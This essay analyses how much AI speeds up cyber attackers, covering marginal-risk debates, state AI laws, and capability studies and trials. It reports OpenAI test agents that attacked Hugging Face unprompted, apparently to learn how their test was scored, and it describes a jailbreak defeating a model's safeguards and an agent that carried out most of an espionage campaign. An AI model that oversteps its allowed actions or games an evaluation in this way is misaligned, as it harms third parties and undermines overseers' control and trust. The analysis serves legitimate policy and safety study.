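The administration also made a marginal-risk argument. An official told Axios that other models were not national-security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Anthropic was considering what this jailbreak had added to existing tools, while the official was considering what the whole model would add if its safeguards failed. The Center for AI Safety made the best argument for the official's approach when it said that Anthropic had judged the version without strict safeguards too dangerous to release, so if Fable 5's safeguards were easy to defeat, the public had access to something roughly as dangerous.

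The answer depends on how much of Mythos the jailbreak opened up. Officials told Fox Business that it exposed the model's full cyber abilities, but they published no test showing this. A senior official also said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to a POLITICO report relayed by We Got This Covered. But the NSA could have confirmed that the technique worked without finding that it gave an attacker anything new. The public evidence favours the narrower reading, though much of it came through Anthropic.

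The R Street Institute objected that the government had taken no action against GPT-5.5 even though the same technique worked on it. The government became somewhat more consistent later in June, when it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, reportedly over similar cybersecurity concerns.

### Small gains that add up

The hardest objection to counting only marginal risk is that it can lead assessors to approve a series of releases whose combined effect nobody would have approved. Suppose seven successive models each make experts 11 per cent faster than the model before. An assessor who compares each release only with its predecessor finds the same reassuring speedup factor of 1.11 every time. The table shows the effect on the team from the earlier example, which has 5,200 working hours a year, enough for 52 operations of 100 hours each without AI.

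| After release | Speed compared with no AI | Hours per operation | Operations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 90 | 58 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 81 | 64 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 73 | 71 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 66 | 79 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 59 | 88 |
| 6 | 1.87 | 53 | 97 |
| 7 | 2.08 | 48 | 108 |

By the seventh release the team has more than doubled its output. Each release also adds more operations than the last, because the 11 per cent gain applies to a larger number. The first release adds about six operations a year and the seventh about eleven, but an assessor who looks only at the percentage gain would call them equally harmless.

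A small gain can also bring a 200-hour exploit within reach of a team that can spare only 40 hours. If existing models make the team 4.6 times as fast, the job takes 43.5 hours. A further 11 per cent increase in speed reduces that to 39.2 hours.

Defenders of the marginal view can accept all of this and still argue that blocking any one of the seven models would not have stopped the total from doubling, because operators would have used a rival product or waited for the next release. On their view, the doubling is a reason to patch faster or to set rules for every developer at once, but a poor reason to single out one company.

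That answer works when good substitutes already exist. It is much weaker for a developer ahead of everyone else, because no rival can yet replace its model. Releasing that model may even help rivals build substitutes. Moussouris says Chinese developers have advanced partly by distilling American models, which means training their own systems on the answers of stronger ones. The Center for AI Safety reported that Anthropic has accused Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's abilities this way through almost 29 million exchanges. If distillation works as well as these accusations imply, releasing a model today improves the existing tools that later models are compared with, so those later models seem to add less risk.

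### Which baseline to use

Much of the disagreement comes from people choosing different baselines without saying so. In the table below, an expert again works 2.0 times as fast with the new model as without AI. The other speeds are invented.

| Baseline | Expert's speed with it | Gain from the new model | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 | 2.0 | How much AI has helped attackers in total |
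| Last year's best models | 1.3 | 1.54 | How much faster attackers have become in a year |
| Today's freely downloadable models | 1.6 | 1.25 | What attackers would lose if every developer withheld its closed models |
| Today's best rival products | 1.8 | 1.11 | What attackers would lose if one developer withheld its model |

The right baseline depends on the decision. A hospital planning its defences needs to know how much faster attackers have become since its last security review, so last year's models are the better comparison. The bottom row is of little use to the hospital because its attackers can use every model on the market.

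A developer deciding on its own whether to release a model can reasonably compare it with rival products. But if every developer does this, each can use the others' models to justify releasing its own. Two companies with equally dangerous models would both report a marginal gain of 1.0, meaning no increase over the other's model, and both would be right that withholding only their own model achieves nothing.

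A government can restrict every company in its jurisdiction, so it should measure a new model's gain against downloadable models, which nobody can recall. In June 2026, US officials could have put controls on GPT-5.5 as well as Fable 5, so the availability of GPT-5.5 was a weaker argument against controlling Fable 5 than Anthropic suggested. Kimi K2.7 was the most important model on Anthropic's list because US officials could not restrict it. Even if they had banned every American model, attackers could still have used it to do what the jailbreak had shown.

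The baseline also depends on who the attacker is. The newsletter post *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* argues that Mythos is much more dangerous in an amateur's hands than GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, but that the difference is probably far smaller for a rival state with hundreds of offensive specialists. This is plausible for capability uplift, since experts can fix whatever the weaker model gets wrong. It is less convincing for throughput uplift, because the fixes take up their time. The post does not measure either effect.

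### What withholding a replaceable tool achieves

If attackers can switch to something almost as good, withholding a model prevents little. Moussouris thinks this happened in June. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that the shutdown inconvenienced Chinese users but did not slow them down, because they carried on with GPT-5.5 and other capable models. She gave no evidence of what they did in those weeks. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue more broadly that the United States cannot use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading.

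A substitute may also be harder to monitor. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can detect and stop misuse. Nobody can do that for a model that runs on an attacker's own machines. If a ban moves an operator from Fable 5 to such a model, the attacks may be slightly slower, but the authorities lose a chance to notice them.

However, a model that others will eventually match has no equal substitute until they do. Moussouris expected many foreign and open models to catch up with Fable and Mythos within months. Withholding a model until then prevents some operations, and defenders could use the time to patch. The number prevented depends on how far behind the substitutes are. The team with 5,200 hours can run about 94 operations a year with tools that make it 1.8 times as fast and 104 with the new model, so withholding the model for six months prevents about five operations.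 If the best substitute made the team only 1.2 times as fast, the same delay would prevent about 21.

This arithmetic supports withholding a model that is far ahead of existing tools but gives little reason to withhold one that is slightly ahead. Anthropic and the open letter's signatories disagree about which of these describes Mythos 5, and neither has published a timed comparison. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks does at least account for how far each one takes a user beyond existing tools.

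### Tellis and Mowshowitz on the size of the losses

Even if AI adds a real risk beyond that of existing tools, the risk may be worth accepting if the harm is small and the benefits are large. Arthur Tellis made this case on X during the shutdown. He put the worldwide cost of cyber espionage and attacks at less than 0.01 per cent of the value that the IT economy produces, and probably less than one per cent of the value of widely available AI. He argued that most operations do not use zero-days, and that AI's benefits to science, software and ordinary work far outweigh the danger that someone will turn patches into exploits. He called cyber risk a tax on those benefits. He could see no justification for the controls except specific intelligence that a particular rival was using the models to attack particular sensitive systems.

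The first of his figures looks too low. The White House estimated that a single attack in 2017, NotPetya, cost more than $10 billion, while one basis point of the world's economic output that year was roughly $8 billion. His general claim could still hold if the figure were much higher, since the benefits would far exceed losses of even one per cent.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered that past losses are the wrong measure. He argued that if security failed completely, no IT would work, so security is worth as much as everything that depends on it. He compared Tellis's reasoning to playing down bioweapons because pandemic defence gets a small share of the budget. He wrote that fire departments can seem absurdly strict, but would not if a fire could still destroy a whole city. He also rejected the demand for specific intelligence, because a government often learns which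 system an enemy is targeting only after the enemy has broken into it.

A modest increase in risk can be expensive when the worst case is bad enough. Suppose the chance of a collapse that costs $2 trillion is 1 in 200 each year. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, yet about 95 per cent of decades would pass without a collapse, and anyone judging by the record of such a decade would put the loss at zero. If a new model raised the chance to 1 in 180, an increase of 11 per cent, the expected loss would rise by about $1.1 billion a year.

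Nobody knows the true probability, or whether faster operators would raise it in proportion. A national collapse would probably take more than additional intrusions of the usual kind. Mowshowitz did not claim that the danger justified these controls. He called the policy a fiasco and thought Anthropic's data retention and monitoring had probably made releasing Fable 5 safer than withholding it. He also conceded that anyone estimating Tellis's tax has to consider whether the world will soon bear it anyway.

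## The view that the danger begins when no human is needed

Both views described so far assume that a person is running the attack. Others think the danger changes in kind once an attack can go ahead without one, because they see the human operator as a safeguard. An operator gets tired, costs money, can go to prison and sometimes refuses an order. A model that makes her faster doesn't remove these limits.

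### What the need for people prevents

A team of ten that works twice as fast with AI is still limited by ten people's working hours. If no step of an attack needs a person, the limit becomes money and computing power. Suppose a fully automated intrusion costs £500 in computing. A group with £1 million could attempt 2,000 as soon as it had rented the machines, without spending years training specialists. The shortage of skilled attackers would no longer protect anyone, though other limits would remain, since someone would still have to read the stolen data or launder the ransom.

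A large operation also needs many people to cooperate and keep quiet, and any of them may leak the plan, defect, or refuse to do something they think goes too far, such as shutting down a hospital. Governments can threaten these people with arrest or sanctions, but such threats do not work on software.

This argument is weaker when a human gives the agent its task, because that human can still be deterred. Autonomy may let one person carry out an attack that once required twenty. But a tool that cuts the team from twenty to four already removes sixteen people who might have refused to take part, even if the remaining four supervise every step.

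Developers can replace some of the refusals that are lost when no human is needed. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models that block requests for ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive. That works for models on a company's own servers, but an attacker who has downloaded a model can remove its safeguards.

Responsibility is another concern. A specialist who orders an agent to break into a bank is responsible for the break-in, but if the agent strays to another target, she did not order that attack, the developer did not intend it, and the company running the agent may not have known about it. Criminal law mostly depends on what a person intended or recklessly risked. When California's legislators wrote their AI law, they had to describe some of the conduct that worried them as conduct that would be a crime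 if it "had been committed by a human".

The last reason is that the system may act against everyone's wishes. Sanctions, treaties and threats of retaliation work only if someone can decide to stop.

The argument about labour concerns autonomous execution. It is separate from the worry about unsanctioned action, in which a system acts against everyone's wishes, and a person can accept either argument and reject the other.

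### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August.

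METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated. It reported in August that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had taken part, and that the main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked.

The attack on Hugging Face is the leading case of unsanctioned action. OpenAI had asked for hacking, but nobody had ordered this attack, so there was nobody to deter from ordering it.

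The incident shows that an AI system can attack a real company without anyone wanting it to. It is much weaker evidence that such attacks are worse than those ordered by people. A spy or an extortionist inside Hugging Face would have looked for whatever was most valuable or damaging, while the agents, according to METR, were mostly after information about a test. The skills they used would also have been useful to a hostile team, so the attack is also a reason to worry about AI that speeds up human operators.

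### How California, New York and Illinois drew the line

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for assessing and managing "catastrophic risk" and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. The act's definition of catastrophic risk matters mainly because it determines what developers have to look for, since the act does not ban any model.

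Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
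- engage, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition would cover a chemist who makes a nerve agent with a model's expert help and kills 60 people. It would not cover an intrusion specialist who uses the same model to write a self-spreading program, checks every line, and causes $2 billion of damage, because she supervised the work. If she had given the task to an AI agent and left it unsupervised, the definition would cover the same damage.

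There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently. Very few people can make a nerve agent, so expert help may determine whether an attack happens, whereas many people can already hack. Help with code is also useful to defenders. But the legislature did not make this case in its findings. It listed "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the possible catastrophic risks, beside biological attacks and loss of control, and did not mention human oversight there.

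Earlier legislative texts also covered models that help people carry out attacks. SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a model that "conducts or instructs" cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to Inside Global Tech. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* describes the condition as "precise instructions" for the attack. In July 2025, SB 53 still included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing that month.

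The words about assistance were gone by September. The July text also covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", but the final version covers only harm from a single incident. A gang that uses a model to do $1 million of damage to each of 2,000 companies causes $2 billion of damage in total, but if each attack is a separate incident, none comes close to the threshold. So harm from throughput uplift can fall outside the law, even if the operators leave most of the work to an agent.

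The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September analysis that legislators had narrowed the bill, including several definitions, to address opponents' concerns. The analysis did not explain the new wording on cyberattacks, so it is hard to read the final text as a considered judgement that helping a human hacker is safe.

The act also contains a version of the marginal-risk argument. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad type of AI model that includes Claude and GPT. Under this exclusion, a developer can cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot, so it could not use the comparison with rival models that Anthropic made when it defended Fable 5. The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include the NSA's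 use of Mythos if that use is lawful.

New York adopted almost the same definition as California. Its governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version used the term "critical harm", which covered weapons of mass destruction and autonomous conduct. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced this with California's "catastrophic risk". The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's condition for cyberattacks word for word.

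Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also copied the definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois version "virtually identical" to the other two. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers in Illinois have until 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire independent auditors to check their compliance. The Illinois law does not require an assessment of how much a model speeds up human hackers.

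The three laws are also less strict about unsanctioned action than their definitions suggest. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would not count under that heading if nobody was hurt. A separate heading covers models that deceive their developer to evade the developer's controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

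The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign, instead lists cyber offence separately from loss of control. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), these are two of the four kinds of systemic risk to which signatories must pay particular attention. Gilbert + Tobin describe the other two as weapons of mass destruction and the manipulation of human behaviour and opinion.

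| Text | Cyberattacks it covers | Does help for a supervising human attacker count? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Attacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or instructs | Yes, if the instructions are precise |
| California SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attacks that a model conducts or assists | Yes |
| California SB 53 as enacted, New York RAISE Act as amended, Illinois SB 315 | Attacks with no meaningful human oversight | No |
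| EU code of practice | Cyber offence as a category of its own | Yes |

A developer that has signed the code and also operates in California therefore has to examine cyber offence for Europe even if a human stays in charge. The European list does not define how large a speed-up is too large, so the developer and the regulator have to make that harder measurement themselves.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

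Less than two months after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic disclosed a case that showed how hard the law's line would be to apply. A group the company calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to spy on organisations in several countries. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while humans chose the targets and approved key steps.

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic report that the group connected Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to ordinary security-testing tools. The agent mapped its targets' internet-facing services and, in one case, got into a victim's cloud network through a flaw in a public web server. There it collected passwords and keys, used them to reach other machines, and prepared tens of thousands of internal records for download. It decided what to probe next without waiting for instructions, but a human directed the final download.

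Nobody has described the campaign as unsanctioned. The agent did what the group wanted, so this was autonomous execution. Whether it had "no meaningful human oversight" depends on which part of the campaign one looks at. Humans picked the victims and controlled the removal of the data, which sounds like oversight, but for long stretches in between, the agent moved through a network with nobody directing each step. None of the three state laws defines "meaningful", so a developer assessing a similar risk could argue for either reading.

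Anthropic's broader data suggest that most malicious users do much more of the work themselves. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that 69 per cent had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, had used it to spread between machines inside a network. A law that covered only unsupervised attacks would miss most of what these people were doing.

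The pattern may be changing. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second, and more people with low or middling skills used the model in live operations. Better detection may explain part of the rise, according to the study. The study also covers only those customers of a single company who left enough detail to analyse.

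GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, even though it used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how the group set up an agent to link the techniques together. This is good support for the view that autonomy matters most. However, the scoring system, which Anthropic devised, gives more points for tools that can automate actions, so some of the link between autonomy and risk was built in. The study did find that the choice of tool alone made no statistically detectable difference to an account's risk.

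### What 80 to 90 per cent would mean

If humans did 10 to 20 per cent of the labour, one operator could run at most five to ten times as many operations as before under Amdahl's law, even if the model's share took no human time. The team with 5,200 working hours a year could therefore run at most 260 to 520 operations instead of 52. Even with this large speed-up, the number of skilled people would still limit how many operations the team could run.

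The real limit on the speedup may have been lower, partly because of errors. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, a late-2025 assessment, describes the campaign as the work of a skilled team that got more done with a model's help. People routinely checked the model's output, which sometimes reported flaws that did not exist or misdescribed the stolen data. If an operation that would take 100 hours without the model still needs 10 hours of human work plus 15 hours of checking, the team is four times as fast, not ten.

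A percentage of "work" can also mean a share of commands issued or of human hours saved. An agent may issue 90 per cent of the commands in an operation because it issues them very quickly, while the humans spend their time on the few decisions that need thought. Only the share of human hours saved can be used to work out the maximum number of operations a team could run. Anthropic cannot measure that share well, because it can see what customers do with Claude but not how long they spend planning, reading or using other tools.

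The group also had to build the system that connected Claude to its tools. Suppose this took 1,000 hours of skilled work. Spread over 50 operations, that adds 20 hours to each, so an operation that needs 10 hours of human work takes 30 in total, and the team is 3.3 times as fast. Spread over 1,000 operations, it adds only one hour to each, and the team is 9.1 times as fast. A group that plans a long campaign, or shares its software with other teams, therefore gets much closer to the ceiling than one that attacks only a few targets.

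The estimate is a poor basis for judging how much faster the operators became. It may still be right, since it came from the company with the best view of what the model did in the campaign.

### Where help turns into autonomy

The next table shows the same team with smaller and smaller human shares, leaving out the cost of checking and of building the system.

| Human share of labour | Human hours per operation | Most operations a year | Compared with no AI |
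|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 52 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 104 | 2 |
| 20% | 20 | 260 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 520 | 10 |
| 5% | 5 | 1,040 | 20 |
| 1% | 1 | 5,200 | 100 |
| 0% | 0 | No limit from labour | No limit from labour |

The largest gains in the table come when people are almost out of the process. Cutting the human share from 100 to 50 per cent adds 52 operations a year, while cutting it from 5 to 1 per cent adds 4,160. People who worry about autonomy are therefore right to focus on that stage.

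But a rule that applies only once no human is needed would take effect after most of those gains had arrived. The team's victims would notice attacks rising from 52 a year to 5,200, but they could not tell whether someone had spent an hour on each one. By then, the shortage of skilled people would already be a very weak safeguard.

The wording of the state laws makes this harder. An operator who spends an hour on each attack might choose the target carefully and stop the agent from doing anything reckless, or she might approve whatever appears on her screen. The table does not distinguish between these cases, but a court would have to decide which of them counted as meaningful oversight. Attackers could also add an approval step that does nothing, and the attack would be just as harmful.

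The line is much easier to draw for unsanctioned action, because whether a human ordered an attack does not depend on how many hours that human spent on it. Throughput uplift and unsanctioned action may share a cause, since an agent that works alone for longer has more chances to do something its user did not ask for. But a model can still take a hostile team from 52 operations to 5,200 while obeying perfectly, and one that is only moderately useful to operators can still attack the wrong company.

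### What the UK institute measures

The line is useful only if someone measures how close models are to it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published some of the best public evidence on this. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports on two kinds of test.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would need. To estimate it, AISI used a set of self-contained tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the times for the rest. It then ran models on all the tasks and calculated how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent time horizon is the task length at which a model would succeed four times out of five.

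The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes, measured in an expert's working time rather than the model's. AISI would expect the model to solve 80 per cent of similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, using no more than 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. If H is the horizon now and D is the doubling time in months, the horizon after t months is:

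H × 2^(t/D)

A 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI could not say whether this was a new trend, partly because the tests had become too easy. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

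AISI's other tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising and measuring attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The same version of Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, a range no model had solved before.

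Only months before these results, in late 2025, Irregular thought fully autonomous intrusions were still out of reach because models lost track of long plans, failed to retain information about a network and recovered badly from dead ends. A model that completes a 32-step attack has overcome those problems at least some of the time. Even three successes in ten can be enough for an attacker who can try again, because five attempts, if independent, give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

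On a real network, though, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders. AISI's ranges represent small networks with no active defences, and the attacker starts with access already gained, as the NSA's analysts did. The institute is developing ranges with defences. Its results so far are good evidence that models can carry out long attacks in easy conditions, but they don't show how the same models would fare against an organisation that actively defends itself.

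The tests also leave out human teams, which matters more for the dispute about speed. Suppose an operation consists of ten steps in a row, each taking an expert 16 minutes, and a model succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time. If it cannot recover from a failure, its chance of finishing the operation alone is:

0.8^10 = 0.107

An assessor testing for autonomy would see the model fail about nine times out of ten, but the same model would look very useful if tested with an expert who does any step it gets wrong. On average she does two of the ten steps, so she spends 32 minutes instead of 160 and works five times as fast, not counting the time she spends checking.

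The example is deliberately simple. A real model may fail repeatedly on the steps that take an expert longest, in which case she would save much less time. An assessor cannot tell from a success rate, even an accurate one, whether the example or this case is closer to the truth.

To find out, AISI would need to time comparable experts working on its tasks with a model. It has already timed experts working without one on many of those tasks.

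## How much faster AI makes skilled operators

AISI has already paid RAND, a non-profit research institute, to run a trial that compared people hacking with and without AI, but the participants were not experts. AISI commissioned the trial because little was known about how much models help non-expert attackers.

### RAND's trial below expert level

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment run between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave 157 people capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A randomly chosen half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some participants were novices. The others, whom RAND called technical participants, knew more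 about computers, and a few had some background in cybersecurity.

The challenges formed three attack chains, each covering an attack from start to finish. In general, AI did not change the number of people who completed a chain by a statistically significant amount. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

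A trial of this size can't reliably distinguish an 18-point gain from chance. Suppose that 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and that 48 per cent of the first group finished the chain, compared with 30 per cent of the second. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −3 to 39 points, so the true effect could be zero or twice the observed gain. With the same starting rate, a trial would need roughly 1,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point effect. RAND's result therefore doesn't show that the models were useless to the participants.

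The speed figures are just as uncertain. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither result was statistically significant. Both figures also leave out everyone who failed, which can hide part of the gain. Suppose five people can each finish a challenge in three hours without AI. With AI they need 1.5 hours each, and five less skilled people also finish, in four hours each. The average time among finishers falls only from 3 hours to 2.75, although AI has made the original five twice as fast.

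Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, more than it sped up every step, and an expert doesn't need that help. The models' safeguards also slowed people down. Half of those with AI met a refusal, and 40 per cent of those who did had to follow up at least three times. An attacker with a downloaded model could have avoided this delay.

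The technical participants were the trial's closest match to skilled operators, and they appeared to gain less from AI than the novices did. This does not establish that experts gain even less, because experts spend their time on harder work than the easiest chain, and too few participants completed the harder chains to measure how much AI helps with them.

### The retest with an agent

The trial gave people up to eight hours and some of the best chatbots of August 2025, but it was out of date by the time RAND published it in May 2026. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, with model use costing less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened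 only when processes stopped responding.

Two things had changed since then. The models were newer, and Claude Code could run commands and correct its own mistakes, whereas a chatbot's user had to understand its advice and carry it out. Sperisen and colleagues did not test these changes separately. At least one model also saved time by using the progress that a different model had left on the target.

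RAND concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That is plausible given how little the researchers did, but the retest had no human participants, so it didn't test whether novices could. The targets were also passive, and Sperisen and colleagues think future tests need defenders who can notice an attack and respond.

The retest suggests that skilled operators can now delegate to AI some jobs they used to do themselves. Suppose an expert needs five hours to do one of the challenges by hand, but only 15 minutes to write instructions for Claude Code and check the result. Claude Code then makes her 20 times as fast on that job. Both the five hours and the 20-fold speedup are guesses, because RAND never timed experts on the challenges.

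### The NeuroGrid contest

The most detailed public figures on skilled people come from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour capture-the-flag contest in November 2025. Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, organised the contest, which had 36 challenges in nine fields, such as forensics and secure coding. According to the company's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, 1,078 teams tried at least one challenge, of which 958 were all human and 120 used AI agents that people supervised. The report does not name the AI models.

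Hack The Box compared the two kinds of team at several levels of the ranking. A figure of 2 in the table means the AI-assisted teams solved twice the share of challenges, or solved them twice as fast.

| Teams compared | Advantage in share solved | Advantage in speed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

The report's summary describes the elite teams as three to four times faster. However, the best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32, and three challenges went unsolved by every team that used AI. Taken at face value, the table shows that AI made weak teams more capable and strong teams faster.

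Comparing the AI-assisted teams with the human-only teams does not measure uplift, mainly because they were different people who chose for themselves whether to use AI. A team that arrives with a working system of agents probably has more programming experience, and more time to prepare, than one that signs up for fun. More than half of the human-only teams that tried a challenge solved none, so many of them may have been beginners. Comparing only the best teams reduces this problem but introduces another. Hack The Box selected the elite teams by their rank in the contest, and AI may have lifted some middling teams into that group, while the human-only teams had to get there without it.

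The elite group may also be very small. Five per cent of 120 teams is six, and the report does not give the number of AI-assisted teams in its top 5 per cent. It also does not state how many people each team had or whether the solving times include breaks. If they do, some of the fourfold advantage comes from agents being able to work through the night while human teams sleep.

The way Hack The Box averaged its results makes the advantage of AI-assisted teams in solving challenges look larger. These teams solved 27 per cent of challenges and human-only teams solved 16 per cent, a ratio of about 1.7. The company got its figure of 3.2 by calculating a ratio for each challenge and averaging the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that almost nobody solved. For example, if 40 per cent of AI-assisted teams and 20 per cent of human-only teams solved one challenge, and 5 per cent and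 1 per cent solved another, the ratios would be 2 and 5. Their average is 3.5, although the AI-assisted teams would have solved only about 2.1 times as much overall.

Published accounts disagree on whether AI made the average team faster. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43 per cent faster across all teams that solved at least one challenge, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the same teams as marginally slower. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams, which seems inconsistent with a table showing that they gained the most in challenges solved. All three accounts report large gains for the best teams, but all rely on Hack The Box's data.

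Hack The Box also had a commercial interest in the result. Its report carries the slogan "Stop Hiring Like It's 2025" and advises employers to spend more on training people to work with AI, which the company sells. The figures may still be accurate, but an outside analyst might have chosen different averages and would probably have published the number of teams behind each one.

NeuroGrid is decent evidence that some skilled teams were already solving security puzzles much faster with AI in late 2025, but it doesn't reliably show how much faster. Even if the 4.1-fold figure is right, it applies to puzzles, which cover only part of an operator's work. In the earlier 100-hour example, doing 60 of the hours' work 4.1 times as fast would make the whole operation about 1.8 times as fast.

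In RAND's trial, novices seemed to gain more speed than technical participants, but in the NeuroGrid contest the top teams gained more than the rest. This may be because RAND's participants had chatbots, which mostly give advice, and novices need advice more. The contest teams had agents, which do the work themselves, and a skilled person is better at telling agents what to do and noticing when they go wrong. The difference could also come from chance in RAND's trial and self-selection in the contest.

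### Skilled defenders

Defenders have been easier to study, since their work is legal and many employers are willing to have it timed. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Most such emails are harmless, but a security analyst normally has to check each one. Bono recruited 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft and gave each 25 emails to classify. Their pay depended partly on speed and accuracy.

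Each analyst was randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first worked without AI, on emails in random order. The second started with the emails the agent had flagged as malicious and could see its verdicts and reasons. The third got the emails in the same order as the second but did not know that AI was involved. This third group let Bono separate the benefit of a better order from the benefit of reading the agent's verdicts and reasons.

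Bono concluded that analysts with the agent could find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83 per cent of the gain came from having fewer emails in the queue. This assumes that analysts never open the emails the agent has judged harmless, which the product closes automatically. Bono's collection had 93 emails, of which 11 were malicious, and the agent had classified all of them correctly, so an analyst who trusted it had 11 emails to check instead of 93. With a less accurate agent and a larger share of malicious emails, the gain fell to 3.1 times.

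The agent hardly made analysts faster when they went through the whole queue. Those who saw its verdicts took an average of 50.5 seconds per email, against 56.9 seconds for those without AI. That is a speed-up of 1.13, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The same well-run trial therefore produced speed-ups of both 6.5 and 1.13, and the larger figure comes mostly from work that the analyst no longer does.

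Trusting the agent led analysts to repeat some of its mistakes. Bono planted some errors in the agent's verdicts. When it wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed the email 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for analysts who judged the same emails without AI.

Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. Random assignment protects the trial from the self-selection that weakens NeuroGrid, but Microsoft still chose the task, supplied emails that its own staff had reported, and decided what to measure. Sorting reported emails suits the product unusually well, because nearly nine in ten were harmless.

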